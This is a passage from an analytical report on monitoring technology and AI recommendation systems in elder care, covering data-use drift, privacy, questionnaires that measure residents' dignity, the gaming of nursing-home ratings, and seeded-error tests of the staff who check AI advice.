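Auditors can get round part of this problem by looking for sensor data in disciplinary files, letters to families and replies to complaints, which show how people used it. If eight of a home's 20 disciplinary files cite a sensor that the home told residents was only for preventing falls, the home has used it for something else, whatever purpose staff entered in the log.

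### Monitoring staff, informing families and settling disputes

Well-documented cases of such drift in eldercare seem to be scarcer than warnings about it. In *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage*, Crowther and McGregor (2022) list staff monitoring among the current uses of technology in social care. They worry that managing care workers this way will push them towards completing timed tasks and leave less room for empathy. Tracking staff response times to judge human control also uses resident monitoring to watch staff. That may be justified, but the home should tell both residents and staff about it.

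Article 26 will require employers in the EU to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't list which uses of the data about staff are acceptable.

Monitoring intended for staff can also cover the person receiving care. American law requires home-care workers paid through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to record electronically when and where they provide care. The declared purpose was largely to prevent fraud. But a system that tracks a worker's location during a visit also shows where her client is. In *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021), Alexandra Mateescu of the research institute Data & Society describes how these systems intruded on the people receiving care.

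Informing families can do harm even when relatives mean well. Children may use the data to argue that a parent can no longer live at home, as some older people feared.

Disputes are the hardest case, because using data outside its declared purpose may protect the resident. *Cameras on Beds* (Berridge, Halpern and Levy, 2019) surveyed American nursing homes and assisted living facilities about cameras in residents' rooms. Respondents saw a role for cameras in investigating abuse but also raised concerns about residents' privacy and dignity. If a resident says a care worker hit her and a sensor can show who was in the room, few people would want the home to ignore the data because the sensor was introduced to detect falls.

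A count of uses beyond the declared purpose can include justified ones, such as investigating suspected abuse. A sensible home would tell residents in advance that it may use the data this way, require a second person to approve each such use, and report the number separately. Without limits, an exception for "safety" could cover almost anything a manager wanted to look at.

### The privacy cost of a fuller log

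A log that lets an outsider reconstruct every decision is also a form of surveillance. The entry for the feverish man at invented home A shows when he slept, who came to his room and what illness he had. It also shows that his care worker took 14 minutes to act after opening the advice. If home A has 20 care workers, its 1,000 monthly recommendations produce an average of 50 timed entries about each worker.

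One option is to keep the most revealing data for the shortest time. A home could delete video and raw sensor readings after 30 days, where the law allows it, and keep the rest of the record until the deadline for complaints has passed. But once they are deleted, nobody can tell whether the sensor or the software was at fault, so the home should keep them for any event that somebody has complained about. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six months as a baseline for retention schedules, so a home with a high-risk system would also have to check which of its data count as automatic logs.

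Aggregation means giving managers totals, such as the override rate for each shift, without the entries behind them. This is enough to notice a change, and it spares individual workers constant scrutiny. It works poorly for small groups, because if only two people work nights, each can work out the other's figures from the total. Totals also can't show what happened to one resident, so the home still needs the detailed entries somewhere.

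Separate access deals with that problem by restricting who can open individual entries. The people who manage and discipline staff would see only totals, while a safety lead or an outside auditor could open entries for a named incident, complaint or planned audit. In a small home, one manager may run the software, supervise the staff and answer complaints, so someone outside the home would have to hold the access to individual entries.

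Residents also need access to the logs. Scottish Care wants logs that residents and families can read to see what happened and why. Relatives should have access only with the resident's permission.

The home can test whether the separation works by recording each time someone opens the detailed log. If people opened it 40 times in three months and only 25 of those times match an incident, complaint or planned audit, somebody should explain the other 15.

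## Measuring dignity from the older person's side

A home can do well on all six counts and still humiliate its residents. Suppose a bed sensor at the invented home A reports at 02:10 that a man is getting up. A care worker reaches him within three minutes, rejects the software's advice to settle him back in bed, and records good reasons. She also scolds him for wetting himself, with the door open and his neighbour listening. The response time, the override, the written assessment and the log are all excellent, but none of them records the scolding he will remember.

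Pauses and complaints come closer to measuring dignity because the older person initiates them. But they capture only objections from people who are able and willing to object. To learn whether the others feel respected, somebody has to ask or observe them, and people disagree about whether doing so would measure dignity.

### The dispute over measurement

On one view, dignity is only the inherent worth that nobody can lose. Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he argued that anything with a price can be exchanged for something of equal value, but a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. On this view, other people can only respect or violate dignity, so a care home can count only violations, such as filming a resident undressed without her consent.

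This view protects people with advanced dementia who can no longer object. It also prevents a home from improving its record by getting residents used to less privacy. And an inspector can often check for a violation by finding out whether a camera was on and whether somebody had consent.

Defenders of questionnaires reply that a person's sense of being respected matters too, and that she is the best authority on it. Clinicians rightly measure pain, which nobody else can feel, by asking the patient. A list of violations also reflects the values of whoever wrote it. One resident may find a bedroom camera degrading, while another may prefer it to a care worker opening the door every two hours. Lists are also bad at capturing the manner in which care is given, so the care worker who scolded the man may not have broken any written rule.

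The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003) that, in medical ethics, the concept of dignity adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. A home should ask about consent, privacy and choice in any case, but if she is right, it doesn't need to ask about dignity as well.

The two main views lead to conflicting recommendations when the records don't match residents' answers. Suppose a bathroom camera ran without consent, and the resident says she doesn't mind. The home should report both facts, since she may truly not mind the camera even though she never consented to it.

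### The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is a set of British questionnaires on the parts of life that social care can affect. *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit SCT4 (ASCOT-SCT4) Guidance* (Towers, Towers and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that people complete themselves. This version covers eight areas, including control over daily life, safety, food and dignity. Each area has one scored question with four possible answers, and each answer has a weight that reflects how much people value the situation it describes. The table paraphrases the answers on control and dignity.

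| Control over daily life | Weight | How the way she is helped affects her view of herself | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as she wants | 1.000 | Makes her feel better about herself | 0.847 |
| Adequate | 0.919 | Has no effect | 0.637 |
| Some, but not enough | 0.541 | Sometimes undermines it | 0.295 |
| None | 0.000 | Completely undermines it | 0.263 |

The score comes from adding the eight weights:

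score = 0.203 × sum of weights − 0.466

A person who gives the best answer in every area scores 1.00. A score of zero represents a state that members of the public considered no better than being dead, and the lowest possible score is −0.17.

This total is a poor guide to dignity. A resident who says that her treatment completely undermines how she feels about herself, but gives the best answer to every other question, scores 0.88, while someone who gives the second-best answer to every question scores 0.76. If a resident's answer on dignity worsens from "sometimes undermines" to "completely undermines", her total falls by less than 0.01.

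Monitoring can even raise the total while making a resident feel less respected. Suppose a camera changes a woman's answer on safety from "adequately safe, but not as safe as I would like" to "as safe as I want", which adds 0.428 to her sum of weights. It also changes her answer on dignity from "no effect" to "sometimes undermines", which subtracts 0.342. Her score rises by about 0.02. Kant's objection applies here because the formula allows a gain in safety to make up for a loss of dignity. A home can avoid the problem by reporting the answers on dignity and control separately.

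ASCOT also asks an unscored question about dignity. In early interviews, some people answered the scored dignity question by describing how it felt to need help at all. The researchers added the unscored question so that people could answer that first, and most then answered the scored question as intended. A survey probably needs a similar extra question about technology, because a resident asked about the way she is helped may think of the care workers' manners and forget the sensor on the ceiling.

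*An assessment of the construct validity of the ASCOT measure* (Malley, Towers and colleagues, 2012) tested the ASCOT questions in interviews with 301 older people receiving publicly funded home care in England. Answers to the question about control agreed very well with a separate scale of control and autonomy. People who said they had as much control as they wanted averaged 12.0 on that scale, and the average fell with each answer reporting less control, to 6.4 for people who said they had none. People who could manage daily activities alone also tended to report more control.

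The evidence for the dignity question was weaker. People answered it more positively if their care workers did the things they wanted done, but their answers were only weakly related to most other signs of good service and unrelated to how they rated their overall treatment by care workers. Malley and colleagues think the problem lies more with the rating than with the dignity question, partly because earlier research had found the rating unreliable and they had collected it about six months before the interviews. That is plausible, but the study still provides little support for the dignity question.

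About 12% of the people who answered for themselves felt that their treatment sometimes or completely undermined them. In a home of 60, that would be about seven residents. Several more would therefore have to feel this way after a new system was introduced before anyone could distinguish the change from chance.

### Two other approaches

The Patient Dignity Inventory, which comes from palliative care, lists 25 problems that the patient rates from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (overwhelming). The problems include feeling like a burden, lacking control over one's life, having less privacy because of illness and care, and not being treated with respect. In *The Patient Dignity Inventory* (2008), Harvey Max Chochinov and colleagues tested it with 253 patients nearing the end of life. The items were highly consistent with one another, and patients gave similar answers when asked again.

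The inventory gives more information about distress than a single question does, but many of its items concern illness, meaning and unfinished business, which a bed sensor can hardly affect. If a camera turned privacy from no problem into an overwhelming one, the total would rise by only four points on a scale from 25 to 125. The privacy item also refers to illness and care needs in general, so a high rating wouldn't show that the camera was the cause.

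Australia requires residential care homes to collect residents' own answers routinely, using two six-question surveys developed at Flinders University. In the care experience survey, residents report how often staff treat them with respect and dignity, support their decisions, and have the right skills, and whether they feel comfortable complaining. The quality of life survey includes independence, pain, mood and relationships. Validation studies found that scores on both surveys tend to rise and fall with scores on established measures such as ASCOT.

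That supports using them as general surveys, but neither mentions monitoring or algorithms. Totals can also hide a serious problem. The experience survey gives up to four points per question, so a resident who says staff never treat her with respect and dignity can still score 20 out of 24.

### Algorithmic care and autonomy in China

Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, asked people aged 60 and over in the Chinese cities of Hangzhou and Ningbo specifically about algorithmic care. The outcome was perceived autonomy, a person's sense that they still direct their daily life and care. Autonomy is an important part of experienced dignity, but measuring it wouldn't show whether someone had been mocked or exposed.

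Huang first interviewed 15 older people to find wording that others would recognise. One phrase, "it feels like there are always eyes in the house", shaped the questions about surveillance.

Huang then ran an experiment with 233 usable responses, randomly assigning people to read one of two descriptions of a care system. In the high-intensity version, the system monitored people continuously, sent alerts and shaped the care that followed. In the low-intensity version, it mainly displayed information, and older people discussed their care with staff. Perceived autonomy averaged 3.66 out of 7 after the high-intensity description and 4.06 after the low-intensity one, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

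Participants read a randomly assigned description, so the description very probably caused the difference. But they were reacting to a short text, not to a system in their home. The descriptions also differed both in how much the system monitored people and in who arranged the care, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Huang then surveyed 298 people who had used or come across real services, such as health monitors and emergency call devices. The table gives the main results as standardised coefficients.

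| Relationship in the survey | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Perceived algorithmic involvement and feeling that the system decides | 0.400 |
| Perceived algorithmic involvement and feeling watched | 0.440 |
| Perceived algorithmic involvement and autonomy | −0.356 |
| Feeling that the system decides and autonomy | −0.294 |
| Feeling watched and autonomy | −0.344 |
| Perceived algorithmic involvement and autonomy, allowing for both feelings | −0.087 |

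The −0.356 means that, among people of similar age, gender and education, those who perceived one standard deviation more algorithmic involvement reported about 0.36 standard deviations less autonomy. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an effect of about −0.12 through feeling that the system decides and −0.15 through feeling watched. Together these account for about three quarters of the −0.356, and the remaining −0.087 could easily be due to chance.

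A survey taken at one time can't show that algorithms made people feel watched and overruled, although the figures are consistent with that explanation. Someone who already feels powerless may notice the system's involvement more. Frailty could also lead to both closer monitoring and less autonomy. The survey covered health and chronic conditions, but the reported models don't adjust for them. The survey also measured how much algorithmic involvement people perceived, so it can't show whether people with more intensive systems felt less autonomous.

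The link between algorithmic involvement and feeling that the system makes the decisions was weaker among people with better digital skills. Huang found no clear sign that these skills also weakened the link with feeling watched, and concludes that they protect people selectively. This may be right, since people who understand a camera are still being filmed. But the two estimates of the skills' effect (−0.174 and −0.071) are close enough, given their uncertainty, that the real effects might be similar.

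### Sixteen views of companion robots

Interviews can reveal objections that questionnaire designers did not anticipate. For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (2021), Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues interviewed 16 Australians aged 65 to 89 who lived alone. They showed each person short videos of a toylike vehicle called Vector, a furry robot dog called Biscuit, and ElliQ.

People disagreed strongly about ElliQ. Several called it intrusive because it kept making suggestions, and one compared this to nagging. Another said she would buy such a robot. Lonely people tended to like its conversation, while people who preferred solitude were especially put off. If a home gave ElliQ to 20 residents, and ten felt more in control and ten felt less, the average could stay the same. A home should therefore report how many residents' scores fell as well as the average.

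People raised several objections about dignity. Some found Vector patronising because it resembled a child's toy. Others minded being expected to treat a machine as company, though nobody complained of being tricked into thinking it was alive. Carmen, aged 82, imagined a visitor finding her talking to a robot and deciding that she was losing her mind and should move. None of the questionnaires above includes a question about whether a device changes how other people see its user.

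Some participants also thought that such robots demean older people as a group, including those who enjoy them. They were applying something like the first view of dignity, on which a person can suffer an indignity without feeling it. These participants would object to a robot dog even if the resident who owned it loved it and rated it highly on a questionnaire. Asking older people is therefore unlikely to settle the philosophical dispute, because they disagree about it themselves.

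The participants never used the robots, and the videos were promotional or flattering. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each opinion is. They are most useful for choosing questions for a larger survey.

### When somebody else answers

A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to answer even simplified questions, such as those described in *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) Easy Read for Older People guidance* (Caiels, Rand and colleagues, 2026). Leaving these residents out would miss the people least able to protect themselves, but a relative or care worker who answers for them has to guess.

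Someone answering for an older person can give their own opinion or their guess at the older person's view. A daughter may think that a camera undermines her mother's dignity but believe that her mother doesn't mind it. ASCOT's proxy version therefore asks for both answers. *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit Proxy (ASCOT-Proxy) Guidance* (Rand, Caiels and colleagues, 2026) recommends collecting both but analysing only the guess at the person's own view, because only that is a valid equivalent of the self-completed questionnaire.

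"Equivalent" has a narrow meaning here. The evidence includes Rand, Towers and colleagues' *Exploratory factor analysis and Rasch analysis to assess the structural validity* (2024), which tested whether answers from care-home staff fit together in the same pattern as self-reports. The patterns could match even if staff rated every area too generously. According to the guidance, a proxy's answers don't replace the person's own.

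Towers, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life*, had staff in English care homes complete the ASCOT questionnaire and three others for 748 residents. Staff left the dignity question blank for 6.2% of residents and the control question for 5.1%, the two highest rates among the ASCOT questions. These shares are small but suggest that staff found dignity hardest to judge. It is also awkward to rate how one's own treatment makes somebody feel. Many ratings were at the top of the scale, which leaves little room to detect improvement. The researchers didn't record whether staff had consulted the resident before answering.

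The same study reports that earlier research found at best "fair" agreement between residents and proxies. Relatives aren't necessarily better judges than staff. *Counting what counts*, a study of nursing-home residents with dementia, notes that relatives' and staff's ratings differ systematically, and that up to 35% of residents in some Canadian homes have no relative or friend to answer for them. If a home used relatives one year and staff the next, its score could change even if nothing had changed for the residents.

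A home can estimate its staff's bias by comparing their reports with the answers of residents who can speak for themselves. Suppose 48 of the 60 residents at hypothetical home B can answer, and 12 of them feel undermined by how staff treat them, but staff identify only three of them. The home should then distrust a staff report that all is well with the 12 residents who can't answer. It can't correct the staff's count for those residents by multiplying it by four, because staff may read people with dementia better or worse than they read the others.

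Many residents may need only some help to answer questions about their quality of life. Towers and colleagues cite Australian figures for early 2024 in which 85% of residents answered for themselves, 30% by survey and 55% in an interview with a helper. In England, response rates among residents are very low. The 85% may exclude people who didn't take part, but it suggests that homes turn to proxies too soon.

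Trained observers can also provide evidence. In Dementia Care Mapping, a method developed at the University of Bradford, an observer records every few minutes what a person is doing and how content or distressed she seems, and notes when staff belittle or support her. Observers could also record whether a resident flinches when a device speaks or hides from a camera under a blanket. But the method takes time and training, and observers normally stay in shared rooms. Watching someone wash to learn whether a camera embarrasses her would also intrude on her privacy.

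Measuring dignity with software that detects emotions may be cheaper than using human observers, but it could harm residents' dignity. *Designing for Dignity* describes a dementia facility that used such software to detect agitation. The software raised many false alarms, and over time staff relied more on its signals than on their own contact with residents.

### Habit, dependence and courtesy

People who can answer may still give answers that are too favourable. The best answer to ASCOT's question about control is that one has as much of it as one wants. A woman who used to choose her own bedtime, but stopped wanting to after a year of being put to bed at eight, can truthfully choose that answer. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. It is hard to tell from real contentment, because some people are glad to have fewer decisions to make.

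Dependence can have a similar effect. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) notes that people who need care are in a comparatively weak position to express and enforce their claims. The fears that keep residents from complaining can also affect their survey answers, especially if a care worker reads out the questions. Other residents like their carers and don't want to get them into trouble.

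A home can measure how the interviewer affects residents' answers by randomly assigning half the residents to a member of staff and the other half to an outsider. If 90% of those interviewed by staff say that staff always treat them with respect, but only 70% of those interviewed by an outsider do, courtesy or fear is probably inflating the staff-collected figure. The outsider's figure may still be too high, since residents may doubt that their answers will stay private.

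Questions about specific acts are less vulnerable to lowered expectations than questions about satisfaction. They also show what the home should change.

| General question | Question about an act | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the way you are helped affect how you feel about yourself? | Was a camera on while you washed this week, and did you mind? | Camera log and consent record |
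| Do you have as much control as you want? | Has anyone told you to stay in bed because a sensor went off? | Alert log and staff notes |
| Do staff treat you with respect? | Has anyone shown your sensor data to your family without asking you? | List of people who opened the data |

Each of these questions combines a fact with a feeling or a missing permission, so the home should record the parts separately. For example, if a resident says a camera was off and the log shows it was on, the home has learned that she doesn't understand the system, whatever she feels about it.

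Intimate acts are worth asking about separately because opinions depend heavily on the task. In a German survey cited by the German Ethics Council, three quarters of the public approved of a robot that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink, but only half approved of one that helps people go to the toilet.

### Linking a change to the system

Even honest and specific answers don't show what caused them. Towers and colleagues warn that ASCOT scores alone can't show a service's impact, because health, impairment and the living environment also affect them. A home therefore needs to measure before the system arrives and compare its results with those of homes that don't have it yet.

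Suppose care home A installs fall-detection cameras in its bathrooms in March, while care home B waits until September. Both ask residents in February and August whether they feel exposed while washing. At A, the share who say yes rises from 10% to 30%. At B, which has no cameras yet, it rises from 12% to 17%, perhaps because both homes lost experienced staff. Subtracting B's five-point rise from A's 20-point rise leaves 15 points that the cameras may have caused.

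The estimate assumes that A would otherwise have changed as B did. If B's share also jumps after September, that assumption becomes more believable, but with only two homes, a new manager at A could still have caused the whole difference. A proper study would introduce the cameras in perhaps 12 homes in stages, in random order, so that keen or well-run homes don't all go first. This is often easier to organise than a trial in which some homes never get the system, because suppliers rarely install everything at once.

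The number of homes matters because residents of one home share the same staff and routines. Suppose 30 people answer in each of 12 homes, and 5% of the variation in answers comes from differences between homes. In a simple comparison between homes, the 360 answers carry about as much information as 147 independent ones (360 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.05)).

Care home residents die or move away, and if those who hated the cameras are the ones who leave, the average response improves even if nobody's opinion has changed. The study should follow the same residents, record why any drop out, and ask again after six months or a year. If distress fades by then, people may have come to accept the cameras, or they may have given up objecting. Offering to switch the cameras off, an option many older people say they want, would help show which.

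Staggering a system's introduction across homes measures the combined effect of the system and any changes made with it. If a home installs cameras and cuts night visits in the same week, residents may feel worse because fewer visits leave them lonely. To separate the two effects, the homes would have to make the changes at different times.

### Alarms that discourage movement

Some indignities are visible in what people stop doing. If a pressure pad sounds an alarm when a resident leaves his bed, he may learn to lie still because the noise embarrasses him or wakes his neighbour. He may then wet the bed instead of going to the toilet.

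US regulators recognise this problem. Nursing-home residents have a right to be free from physical restraints that are imposed for discipline or convenience and that their medical symptoms don't require. In its *State Operations Manual* for inspectors, the Medicare agency says that "position change alarms", such as bed pads, chair pads and clips on clothing, may have the effect of a restraint if a resident can hear the alarm and is afraid to move because of it. The agency lists loss of dignity, reduced mobility, incontinence and disturbed sleep among the possible harms, but it doesn't ban the alarms or treat every one as a restraint.

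The test therefore depends on how the device affects a particular resident, so it suits eldercare AI well, even though the guidance was written mainly for pad and clip alarms. A silent alert to a nurse's phone is less likely than a siren to keep someone in bed. A remote sitter who talks through a wall speaker whenever a resident sits up could have much the same effect as the siren.

The benefits of alarms are also doubtful. *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients* (Shorr and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in 16 hospital nursing units. Training and technical support greatly increased alarm use but didn't reduce falls. Results may differ in care homes or with newer sensors, but a home shouldn't assume that an alarm that reduces a resident's dignity also makes them safer.

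In 2017 the Medicare agency added a question about alarms to the Minimum Data Set, an assessment that often omits falls. Nursing homes report whether they use each type of alarm daily, less often or not at all. The question covers both audible and silent alarms, so the answers don't show how many residents lie in bed listening for an alarm.

A better measure compares falls with movement. Suppose residents of a home get up 6,000 times a month at night and fall 12 times. After the home installs audible alarms, they get up 3,000 times and fall six times. The home can truthfully report half as many falls, but only because residents get up half as often. They still fall once in every 500 times they get up. An operator that claims a large drop in falls, as Signature does, should also publish the movement figures, which its sensors may already collect. It should also ask residents whether they ever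 stay in bed to avoid setting off the system.

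## Counts as targets and direct tests of oversight

A target for fewer falls would reward a home whose alarms keep residents in bed. All six counts can have the same problem once someone's rating, funding or job depends on them. A home can avoid part of this problem by testing oversight directly with cases whose answers the tester already knows.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975, when central banks were setting targets for the money supply. In a first-person account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalls expecting some statistical relationships to weaken after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74. But the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He concluded, in what he meant as a humorous aside, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse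 once people put pressure on it to control something.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime, during which police made the figures look better by leaving offences out or recording them as less serious.

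Goodhart's law implies that a count will become less informative when it becomes a target. Campbell's law implies that the care itself may also get worse. Suppose a regulator treats an override rate below 15% as a sign of rubber-stamping. Staff at hypothetical home A override 98 of 1,000 recommendations, so they need 52 more overrides to pass. They have already rejected the recommendations they doubted, so they pick the 52 more or less at random from the 902 they would have accepted. About 51 of those recommendations are right and one is wrong. The home passes, but residents get the right care in about 912 cases instead of 962.

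Measures can also fail when no one cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. One is mistaking a sign of something for its cause. For example, careful review takes time, but making a review last longer doesn't make it careful.

### Meeting the targets without control

If staff at the hypothetical home B must average three minutes per recommendation, they can meet the target by leaving each one open while they do something else. An auditor could catch a crude version of this, because the log would show 50 hours of review in a month when B had scheduled only 20.

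Setting a target for the number of documented assessments encourages people to give template reasons. Auditors can search for repeated sentences, but this check will probably become less useful because language models can now reword the same empty reason in many ways.

A home that must provide a pause button, or that wants few pauses, can fit a button beside every bed and never explain it to anyone. A manager whose bonus depends on few complaints can settle them informally without recording them, or warn families that a formal complaint will take months. If her target is the share of records that are complete, she can meet it by deleting the incomplete ones.

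Targets can also affect the decisions that a count is supposed to describe. For example, NaviHealth's reported target for lengths of stay may have given care coordinators a reason to agree with the prediction.

### What happened to nursing-home ratings

The clearest example in eldercare is the American star rating. Since December 2008 the Medicare agency has given each nursing home between one and five stars, based on inspections, staffing and quality measures. The inspection results came from government inspectors, but for years the homes reported their own staffing and quality data. The staffing figures covered only two weeks around an inspection.

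Katie Thomas reported in *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (The New York Times, 2014) that nearly two-thirds of the more than 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor quality had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures. In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) studied homes in California and classed 6% to 8.5% as likely to have inflated their self-reported measures. That estimate comes from a statistical model, not audits, and it suggests that most of the homes reported honestly.

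In July 2016 the agency began requiring homes to submit staffing hours from payroll and other auditable records, and in April 2018 it started using these figures in the ratings. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the two sets of figures for more than 14,000 homes in *"Like a Ghost Town"* (2018). Seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll records, and the average decrease was 12%.

Some of that gap may have come from honest counts. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) found that homes had more staff around inspections and fewer at weekends, so even an accurate count of two weeks near an inspection would have overstated staffing for the year.

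Payroll records improved the evidence. In July 2018 the agency cut the staffing rating of nearly 1,400 homes to one star because they had too many days without a registered nurse or had not supplied data it could verify. In 2022 it added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the ratings. It is less clear whether residents got more care as a result, partly because the pandemic disrupted staffing soon after the 2018 downgrades. A payroll record also shows only that a worker was paid for a shift, so it can't replace evidence of what she did.

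Homes could improve another measure by changing which residents it counted. The published rate of antipsychotic drug use leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs may be appropriate. HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) found that the number of residents whom homes reported as having schizophrenia, but who had no such diagnosis in their Medicare claims, rose by 194% between 2015 and 2019. Some of these diagnoses may have been genuine, but an increase that large is hard to explain by illness. Antipsychotic use fell during the 2010s, but anticonvulsant use rose, and about 80% of long-stay residents received some psychotropic drug throughout.

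Publishing measures seems to have improved care as well. *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) examined care after the agency began publishing quality measures in 2002, before it introduced the stars. Care also improved on measures that the agency did not publish, which suggests that homes were doing more than making their published figures look better. The gains were largest in homes that scored well or improved on the published measures, while care in low-scoring homes stayed the same or got worse. Nearly all homes entered the scheme at about the same time, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. *Publication of Quality Report Cards and Trends in Reported Quality Measures in Nursing Homes* (Mukamel and colleagues, 2008) found improvements on several published measures, though not all, and linked them to specific actions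 by the homes.

Counts should therefore still be published, even though some homes will game them. The lesson from the payroll records is to take the figures from records that the home doesn't write, where they exist. No such records show whether a care worker would notice a wrong recommendation, so somebody has to test that.

### False images at airports

The longest-running test of this kind takes place at airport checkpoints. *Aviation Security*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, describes it. Software adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, and the security officers screening the bags are supposed to spot them. Managers must check the results every month, and any officer who identifies less than a target percentage must take remedial training. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints,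 keeps the target secret. It also sends role players through checkpoints with prohibited items, about 6,500 times a year when GAO reviewed the programme.

The false images also keep screeners alert. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and a screener may go years without seeing a real bomb. Care workers who check a system that is nearly always right have the same problem.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these false images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the picture fitted badly into the bag or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. In one typical case, a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

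Screeners at that airport caught 88% of false images on average. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the rest ((0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66). Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore think the scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the false images also do better on a separate certification test.

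The American programme also had more ordinary problems. GAO found that airports did not submit all their false-image results in any year it examined, because of incompatible software and the lack of an automatic upload. This limited the TSA's ability to use the results to improve training. GAO also reported that the TSA judged the pass rates from one of its role-player programmes unreliable. According to HSToday, a security news outlet, GAO watched 26 covert tests in a later review and found that the testing had improved, but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses it exposed had not fully worked. A care home could easily fail in the same way if it ran a test every year and filed the results without fixing the weaknesses they revealed.

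Other fields have adopted the idea or are considering it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows. It proposes planting flaws in the work that human reviewers at AI companies check, and reports finding no published test of those reviewers. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) treats human review of AI in drug development as a safety control that itself needs validation. Published tests of this kind on care-home staff seem just as rare, although researchers have planted errors in experiments with nurses and with programmers, as in *Looks Fine to Me*.

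### Building a test for a care home

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places among real or simulated outputs. In a care home, seeded errors are safest in closed records, which are past cases where nobody will act on the answer. The tester takes old recommendations, some of them wrong, removes the names, and shows a worker what the original reviewer saw. The worker accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives a reason.

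Waiting for natural errors would take much longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites figures for clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47% of cases contained invented content and 3.45% left something out. At the 1.47% rate, a home would have to check about 1,360 cases to find 20 with invented content.

There is reason to seed draft notes with omissions as well as false statements. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems to review. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. People may fail differently, but it is plausible that they also find it harder to notice a missing fact than a false one, because nothing on the page looks wrong when a note leaves out, for example, that a resident refused her lunch.

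The test must also include correct recommendations, because otherwise a worker could score 100% by rejecting everything. (Litvak did not count false alarms, so the 71 may overstate the best system's performance.) The mix should be close to what staff normally see, because if half the recommendations were wrong, staff would soon become more suspicious than they are on an ordinary shift.

### The test at the two invented homes

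Suppose a tester gives each of the invented homes, A and B, 200 closed cases, 20 of which are wrong. At three minutes a case, the test takes each home ten hours, or one hour per worker if ten workers share the cases.

| | Invented home A | Invented home B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Exact 95% interval for the true catch rate | about 56% to 94% | about 1% to 32% |
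| Correct recommendations rejected | 4 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| All recommendations rejected | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

The override rate (last row) is the same in both homes, but the first row shows a clear difference in how well staff catch errors. If staff at both homes were equally good at catching them, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 50,000 tests.

The interval is the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result. The lower end for A is about 56%, the rate at which a home would catch 16 or more of 20 errors only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 94%, the rate at which a home would catch 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

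A's interval is still wide. With 100 wrong recommendations a month, A's staff could be missing anywhere from about six to 44, while B's are missing at least 68. B's manager now knows that her staff's checking barely works, while A's manager knows that her staff's checking is much better than that but can't tell whether it is excellent or mediocre.

This calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that each result is independent. If two night workers handled half the cases and shared a misunderstanding of the software, the true uncertainty would be greater.

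### How little five cases show

A small home may have time for only five seeded errors. If its staff catch all five, the exact interval runs from 48% to 100%, so they could still be missing about half of all errors. If they catch four, it runs from 28% to 99%. Staff who catch half of all errors on average would catch at least four of the five in about 19% of tests.

Even five seeded errors can reveal a serious failure of oversight. If staff catch none of them, their true catch rate is probably below 52%, and the manager should investigate. But five are too few to show improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, a home would need about 80 seeded errors before the change and 80 after it.

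One remedy is to seed five errors a month and total the results over a year. If staff catch 48 of 60, the interval narrows to about 68% to 89%. But the yearly total would hide a sharp decline in the autumn. Alternatively, 12 small homes using the same software could pool five cases each. This would show a good deal about the software and the training but very little about any one home.

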